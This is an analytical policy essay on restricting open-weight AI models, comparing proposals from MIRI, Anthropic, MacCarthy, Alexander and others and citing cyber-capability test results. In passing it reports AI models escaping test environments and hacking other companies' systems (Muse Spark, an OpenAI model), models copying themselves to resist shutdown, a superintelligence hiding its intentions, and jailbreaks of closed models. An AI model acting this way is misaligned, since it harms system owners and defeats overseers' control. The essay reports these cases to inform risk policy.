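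Gomes would build the controls into the chips, which could record what they run and prove it to a regulator. This could slow the spread of dangerous uses without banning the weights, but the chips already in circulation would remain a problem for years. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At MIRI's estimate of about $500,000 for 16 chips, that would be enough for about 320 clusters of 16, each just small enough to stay unmonitored.

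Regulators also have to decide how small a cluster to control. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s, while Aguirre's permissions would start at about 1,000 of them. He mentions one proposal to hinder training spread across many sites by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Such a limit would also make it harder to run the largest open models privately, although users could compress the weights. Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per weight.

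A ban on possession is the only option that makes every private copy illegal. Ordinary owners could easily comply by deleting a file, but the ban would do little to stop a terrorist group that had kept a copy on a spare drive.

### Why MIRI wants to stop before a dangerous model exists

These options work tolerably well for a model that is only somewhat dangerous. None would reliably contain a model that could cause a catastrophe, and this is MIRI's main reason for stopping before anyone trains one. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause such harm directly, or can substantially help develop another model that does. He includes models that someone could modify to do either.

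Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few are needed to run it. Governments can find training sites by their power consumption. To control how models are used, they would have to bring small clusters into monitored sites too, then either look for forbidden activity or check that the clusters ran only approved models. Looking for forbidden uses is much more intrusive than checking that no new model is being trained, because inspectors need to know something about what people are asking.

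Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem even if nobody had published it. Training leaves many copies and saved versions on different machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A developer might secretly keep a copy, and a rival government would have no way to rule that out. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown, the remaining options would be extreme. He cites a RAND report that examines shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics, and thinks even these might fail.

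A small cluster can do a lot of work once it has a model. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens a second, at around 20 tokens a second for each user. At that rate, two servers with 16 chips between them would support nearly 1,500 conversations at once. DeepSeek achieved this by spreading the work over many servers, so two alone would be less efficient, but even at a tenth of that rate they could run about 150 copies of the model continuously.

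The case for controlling only training is weaker for dangers that need a lot of inference. If a model could speed up AI research only by running on tens of thousands of chips, inspectors in large data centres could still stop it from doing so. Barnett accepts this for models that become dangerous by reasoning for longer. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a hidden group with 16 H100s would have little, however many AI assistants it ran. Governments could therefore probably contain some dangerous open models by watching large sites, but not those that give advice on making a weapon, because such advice takes almost no inference.

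### Whether the August 2025 judgement still holds

MIRI's agreement does not restrict inference because Scher and colleagues doubted in August 2025 that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Barnett repeated the conclusion a year later, writing that existing systems "are not catastrophically dangerous", but he gave no test results. He also says that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

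The judgement now looks out of date for the best closed models. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, and a model that contributes to such a speedup is substantially helping to develop its successors. Under Barnett's definition, whether that model counts as dangerous depends on whether one of those successors would be dangerous.

Open models are a harder case because METR's estimate is for a company with enormous compute and some of the field's best researchers. In Raschka's benchmark comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about level with the best closed model on sale at the start of September 2026. By then, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with little supervision. Together, these figures suggest that people may already be able to download a model that could do a noticeable share of an AI researcher's work.

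That conclusion deserves less weight for two reasons. Anthropic's staff can use models that the company hasn't released. Open models also looked weaker on Epoch AI's staff tasks and AISI's long simulated attack than on shorter tests, and research depends on long tasks. The evidence suggests that the best open models can help with AI research but probably can't yet do much of it alone. It doesn't show that they are dangerous, but it no longer justifies a plan that ignores inference. The missing evidence is a direct test of how much a small group could speed up AI research with Kimi K3.1 Pro and a few dozen chips.

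### How delay changes a ban

Under MIRI's agreement, everyone would keep the best open model published before the start date. If open models stay about three months behind closed ones, a ban that began in December 2027 would leave people with a model about as capable as the best closed models on sale that September. Each month's delay in starting the ban would add a month's progress to the capability people permanently kept. The limit on new training could then hold new models well below that level, so the strongest AI most people could legally use would be one released before the ban.

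*A Narrow Path* is meant to work for at least 20 years. A model published just before such a plan began would have to stay harmless for that whole period, even as chips got faster and people learned to get more out of it.

An announced start date could also encourage developers to rush out models before the rules apply. In 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning new machine guns but let them keep those already registered, and manufacturers hurried to register more before the ban took effect. The ban fixed the number of legal machine guns, but any number of people could copy a model released before the deadline. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by applying the rules from the day they announced them, or by requiring developers to keep new weights private during the talks.

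The limit on retraining would weaken too. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If post-training improved at those rates, 10^23 FLOP would do as much after one year as 3 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP does today. To keep the limit as strict as before, governments would have to lower it to between 1.7 × 10^21 and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The lower figure is below the threshold for reporting a run, and a cluster of 16 H100s would reach it in about 30 hours.

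Barnett sorts 15 ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. He thinks they could undo a refusal to allow inspections, and perhaps track down chips that had spread widely. He rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody can predict which release would be dangerous, he recommends acting early.

A ban that came years too soon would needlessly deprive people of useful models. For now, Barnett does not recommend a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, follow what new models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. These measures would make a later ban easier to enforce, but none would restrict open release now. A government that followed his advice might learn that a model was dangerous before the developer published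 it, but would still need a law that allowed it to stop the release.

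## Whether every general-purpose model needs to be closed

Barnett's advice to act early doesn't settle how many models a ban should cover. The strictest policy would close every general-purpose model, since users can turn a harmless one into a harmful one. Hardly anyone campaigns for that outright. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten is popular with people worried about superintelligence, looked at the debate in *Open Questions On Open Weights* in August 2026. He knew of no AI safety organisation that made closing open models its main cause, though a few backed policies that would end them as a side effect. The argument for closing all general-purpose models still matters because, if it is right, permitting any tier of open models undermines the ban.

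### How a permitted model could supply what a ban withholds

Anyone who has a model's weights can build it into an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and feeds the results back to it. They can also retrain it, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1, or have it write training examples for another model. A law that banned dangerous models but left a capable general-purpose model open would therefore leave people with much of what they need to make a banned one.

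Releasing a model also saves others the compute that went into training it. At the speed MIRI assumes, 16 H100s would need about 76 years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. A group that downloads the model can spend its computing time on changing it instead. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many open developers include few guardrails to begin with. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a published model, so a test on release day gives only a lower bound on its abilities.

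The blogger Zvi concludes in *AI #179 Part 2* that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. But he limits the claim to the frontier and accepts that someone can expect AGI and still support open release up to some threshold.

He is right to limit the argument. An agent can't plan much better than the model inside it, and a model trained on a weak model's answers mostly learns what those answers contain. An agent built from a chatbot with one billion weights would be a bad one, and the chatbot's output would be of little use for training a superintelligence. The argument supports a safety margin below the dangerous level, wide enough to allow for whatever users might add. It gives little reason to close models that start far below that margin.

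### Release by tested risk

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose testing each model to decide how open it should be. AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and document their methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Most models could stay fully open. A model that crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value would either be shared only with vetted researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data, or stay on a server where researchers could experiment without downloading the weights. Existing models would not have to be withdrawn, since many may count as low-risk.

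Özcan and colleagues' best evidence is that developers are now inconsistent in deciding whether to release a model openly. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. The comparison therefore shows that the two companies applied very different standards, but not that R1 was equally dangerous.

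OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. Petropoulos and colleagues object that this baseline is a "moving target". If each developer may publish a model 10% more dangerous than the last one, ten releases multiply the danger by about 2.6, even though each increase is small. An independent institute with a fixed threshold would prevent that.

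Testing could still lead to the most capable models being closed. Özcan and colleagues ask whether models will eventually become too capable for any open tier to be safe. They accept that closing such models may be the safest course, though it would leave most of the world without access to them. In that case, their proposal would treat frontier models much as the restrictive plans do, but leave weaker general-purpose models open. Better ways to trace or protect published weights could later allow more capable models to be open again.

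### The same review for open and closed models

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that his company had never advocated banning open models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on business use would do nothing to prevent misuse, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

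Amodei is most worried about authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States has, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether they publish the weights. His second concern is misuse and badly aligned models. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. The testing would have to be global, and Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

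Although none of these measures forbids open release, the first two would slow the companies that make the leading open models. Amodei says that distillation lets Chinese developers get much more from their chips than they otherwise could. In *6 months to live for open models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) calls Anthropic's campaign against distillation regulatory capture, an attempt to use government to protect its own business. He argues that the campaign amounts to asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open models in the United States, because products built on them depend on the models' continued improvement. Anthropic denies wanting such a ban. Enforcement against the accounts that copy Claude at scale would fall well short of one, but sanctions on the companies behind those accounts might come close.

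In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that open models need the same tests as closed ones. He criticises the Trump administration's voluntary safety review for apparently leaving open models out. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from the tests.

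MacCarthy would ban models that fail. Critics reply that anyone abroad could still download them, and he answers that most people get models through sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, both of which American law can reach. A ban would deter ordinary users and companies, but it would do less to stop a group with a few dozen chips of its own and a copy from a file-sharing network. MacCarthy admits that the real gap is companies and servers outside American jurisdiction, and he hopes to close it through cooperation with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

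If the same test were applied to an open and a closed model with identical abilities, the closed one could pass and the open one fail, because only the closed model's filters count in its favour. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, a mandatory test with consequences for failure could soon stop the open release of frontier models, even if its authors oppose a ban.

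### Openness unless the evidence of harm is strong

A third group thinks that governments should allow frontier models to be open unless there is good evidence against it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should restrict a model only as a last resort, when it poses an unacceptable risk that no less drastic measure would reduce. On this view, risk depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and on how confident people can be in their estimates. The article cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control and that AI's real-world effect on pathogen development was unclear.

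The model is also only one place to stop an attack. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. The article also allows for some duties on developers, such as getting an outside evaluation before release, sharing the findings with a body like AISI, and recording why they decided to publish.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) has more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face. They concede that nobody can control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban on open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They want evaluations, red teaming (tests in which people try to make a model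 misbehave) and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique.

Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported two days before the letter that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open models, and that closed laboratories would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI then signed the letter. Zvi points out that Nvidia and Microsoft gain from open models, because free models increase demand for the chips and services they sell. Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has hidden the difficult parts of the question. These motives are a reason to check each side's evidence carefully, though they don't settle who is right.

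All of these positions allow some testing before release. They differ mainly on what should happen afterwards.

| Position | If tests find a serious danger | If the results are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Vetted access, or no release | Keep the weights private |
| Anthropic | Amodei's statement gives no rule | No rule given |
| MacCarthy | Ban the model | No rule given |
| AI Frontiers | Restrict it if cheaper measures fail | Allow release |
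| The open letter | Protections tied to demonstrated harm | Avoid "premature restrictions" |

### How much harm open models add

Open models add harm only where they let people do something that a closed model's safeguards would have prevented. The best measurements are of hacking ability. To estimate how far open models lag, AISI set them 70 short tasks. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

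GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models four to seven months older. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

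In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

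The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is getting the browser to run the attacker's code. The best closed models did this for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did it for none.

These scores measure what each model can do, not how much help a criminal could get from it. The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more practical help from it than from a stronger closed model that refuses. The testers didn't count actual victims, so the results don't show how many extra attacks open models have caused.

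Defenders of open models reply that safeguards on closed models fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lambert adds that a group on the chat service Discord gained access to Anthropic's Mythos during a very limited private trial. The programmer antirez considers open weights the least of AI's risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, as when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July.

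That incident also supports the case for restriction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model, which it could do only because it held the weights. A closed model may well cause the first serious accident, but its developer would have a better chance of preventing a second than if the weights were public.

The evidence on biology is much weaker. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but its answer might be wrong, or useless to someone without laboratory skills. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports, from the US National Academies and RAND. Both found that AI could not yet fully automate making a biological weapon and that anyone trying to make one would still need considerable expertise,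 though RAND warned that language models were rapidly approaching expert level.

AI Frontiers said in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The Kimi K3 results have made that claim outdated for hacking. Nobody in this debate has produced a comparable measurement for biology.

### Whether a lag of some months gives defenders enough time

Alexander thinks a pre-emptive ban is unnecessary because the lag between closed and open models gives defenders enough time. He argues that if closed models turned out safe and open ones dangerous, people would have about six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models.

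On misuse, Alexander argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after the first small one, which he calls a "foreshock". He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only where a foreshock would come too late. A takeover by superintelligence meets this test, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking doesn't, because a few damaging attacks would prompt a ban long before the internet collapsed. He thinks bioterrorism probably doesn't either. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and the first deaths would bring a crackdown.

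He acknowledges a serious objection. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the small danger and the large one. If attempts come at random, the chance of getting no warning is

P(no warning) = e^(−attempts per year × years between the small danger and the large one).

With one attempt every two years and one year between the two levels, the chance is about 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. At two attempts a year, the chance falls to about 14%, which is still high if the result could be a pandemic. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm governments in time.

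The argument also assumes that a ban after the first attack would work. It would stop new releases, but everyone would keep the model the attacker had used. That is tolerable if the next increase in danger comes from a new model, but much worse if it can come from retraining the old one. Alexander believes people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it, but the cheap reasoning upgrade that produced s1 suggests he is too confident.

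Like him, Zvi expects smaller disasters from misuse to come first, provided progress isn't too sudden. But Zvi doubts that people will react until someone gets badly hurt, and the muted response to the Hugging Face hack has strengthened that doubt. He expects open models to match Mythos at hacking within a year, and thinks defenders will fix some of the flaws in time and suffer the consequences of the rest.

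How much an early start helps depends on how long the defence takes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so finding it months earlier helps only if users receive the update quickly. Browser makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

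A few months could be long enough to repair a lot of software, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. For the same reason, Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about "defensive acceleration", the idea of investing heavily in protective technology to stay ahead of attackers.

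Governments could also set the length of the delay themselves. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says open models should ideally stay a year or two behind. If they get too close, it suggests a compulsory disclosure period in which defenders could use a model, perhaps through an API, before the developer published the weights. Moonshot already leaves a short gap. It opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes released their first results on 23 July. Eleven days was enough for a few hacking tests, but repairing the systems at risk would take much longer, so a useful disclosure period would probably have to last months.

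### What closure would cost research and competition

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and says they reduce market concentration. This praise is somewhat more credible because AISI also warns about the dangers of open models. Lambert, who works at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that open models will ever catch up with closed ones. He told Turing Post that they will still drive the next ten years of AI research, because they allow a kind of exploration that companies can't really nurture.

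Companies use open models to keep their data private and to adapt the models to their needs. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate uses. AI Frontiers counted 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 38,000 from Mistral's models by August 2025. These counts show how much people experiment, but many of the derivatives are probably near-copies that nobody uses.

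The price difference is easier to interpret. On the tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about 45 times as much per task with Opus 4.5 ($12.50) as with DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28). Without open competitors, closed companies would have less reason to cut prices. There is little direct evidence of how open models affect the economy as a whole. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of GDP worldwide in the long run, but they present it only as a parallel. The parallel is limited because programmers can read and repair open-source code but not a file of weights.

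People who favour restrictions have suggested ways for some research to continue without open models. Zvi endorses a suggestion from the researcher Neil Chowdhury that laboratories could let scientists examine a model's internal workings without publishing it. Özcan and colleagues' vetted access would do something similar. The host would have to keep the weights on its own machines because downloaded copies can leak, as the first Llama's weights did soon after Meta gave selected researchers download links in 2023. Hosted access would work well for many safety experiments, but a company that chose who got in could exclude its critics, so an independent body should probably decide.

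Competition is harder to replace. MIRI would let people keep existing models, and small ones make up most downloads, so many users would notice little at first. Businesses that host or adapt the strongest open models would suffer more over time as those models fell behind. A rule that closed only frontier models would preserve most of the research and local use described here, and extending it to the whole class would end all of that for very little extra safety.

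### Whether closure concentrates power

Closing the strongest models would leave everyone dependent on whoever ran them. AI Frontiers calls the result "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses rent essential tools from a few large companies. Alexander, who has a similar worry, thinks there are other ways to stay independent in a world with AGI, but that they are fewer and harder.

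Governments can also cut off access to closed models. Kevin Xu writes in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that in June 2026 the United States prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Zvi mentions export controls that temporarily shut down Claude Fable 5. A hospital in Kenya that relied on such a model could have lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington, but nobody could have taken away a copy of GLM-5.2 on the hospital's own computers that way.

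Downloading a model gives people less power than defenders of open weights sometimes suggest. Tim Scott (2026) objects that open weights give the public access to a corporate product without any ownership or say in how the company builds it. AI Frontiers admits that only a few rich companies may be able to train frontier models, and that those companies may publish them only for a time. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a research commons with its own large supply of compute and talent, which would spread the ability to build models as well as use them. Under MIRI's agreement, such a commons could do permitted research but couldn't train a frontier model.

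Zvi argues that keeping sufficiently advanced models closed would leave people freer. If anyone could run such a model without safeguards, he expects that either people would lose control to AI or governments would keep control by watching everyone. Miotti made the same argument for ControlAI. Both arguments depend on how capable an open model must be to become that dangerous, which is unknown. Closing a less capable model concentrates power without preventing any surveillance. Once models are that capable, power becomes concentrated either way, but a few companies under public oversight would probably be easier to restrain than a state that monitors every computer.

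Lambert also argues that if the United States bans a model and China doesn't, bad actors can still get it easily while law-abiding Americans go without. He thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world is nowhere near one. MIRI also thinks a global agreement is necessary, but it wants governments to start working towards one now.

### Findings that would move each side

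A safeguard that survived determined fine-tuning would change the most minds. Casper and colleagues' list of unsolved problems shows how far off that is, although Amodei calls recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training" promising. A convincing test would give independent attackers the weights and a realistic amount of compute, perhaps the 10^22 FLOP that MIRI would leave unsupervised, to try to restore the dangerous ability. If they repeatedly failed, Özcan and colleagues could justify a much higher open tier, and Zvi would have to drop his claim that nothing can make these models safe. If they succeeded within a week, a regulator would have to treat any dangerous ability it had found as available to everyone from the day of release.

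AI Frontiers calls for reliable evidence, and a controlled trial could provide some. Researchers could give one group of novices an open model without safeguards, another a closed model with its safeguards on, and a third only a search engine, then compare how far each got with a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. A large advantage for the first group would provide much of the evidence the article calls for. If the first two groups did equally well, that would suggest closed safeguards prevent little and weaken the case for treating open models more strictly.

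A series of small, recognisable attacks followed by quick government action would support Alexander's advice to wait. A mass-casualty attack without such warning would refute it, but too late to be useful. He could test the advice more safely by watching how governments respond to hacking, where the early incidents are already happening, and whether users can upgrade an old open model as fast as new ones improve.

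MIRI's position is the hardest to test this way, because several years without serious harm from open models would be little evidence about a superintelligence that nobody had built. Reliable predictions of a model's abilities before training would be more useful, since they would show how wide the safety margin has to be. Evidence that people stop finding large improvements in a model a year or two after its release would also help. If those improvements were small, MIRI could safely allow larger open general-purpose models, but if they kept growing, even its 10^24 FLOP ceiling might be too high.
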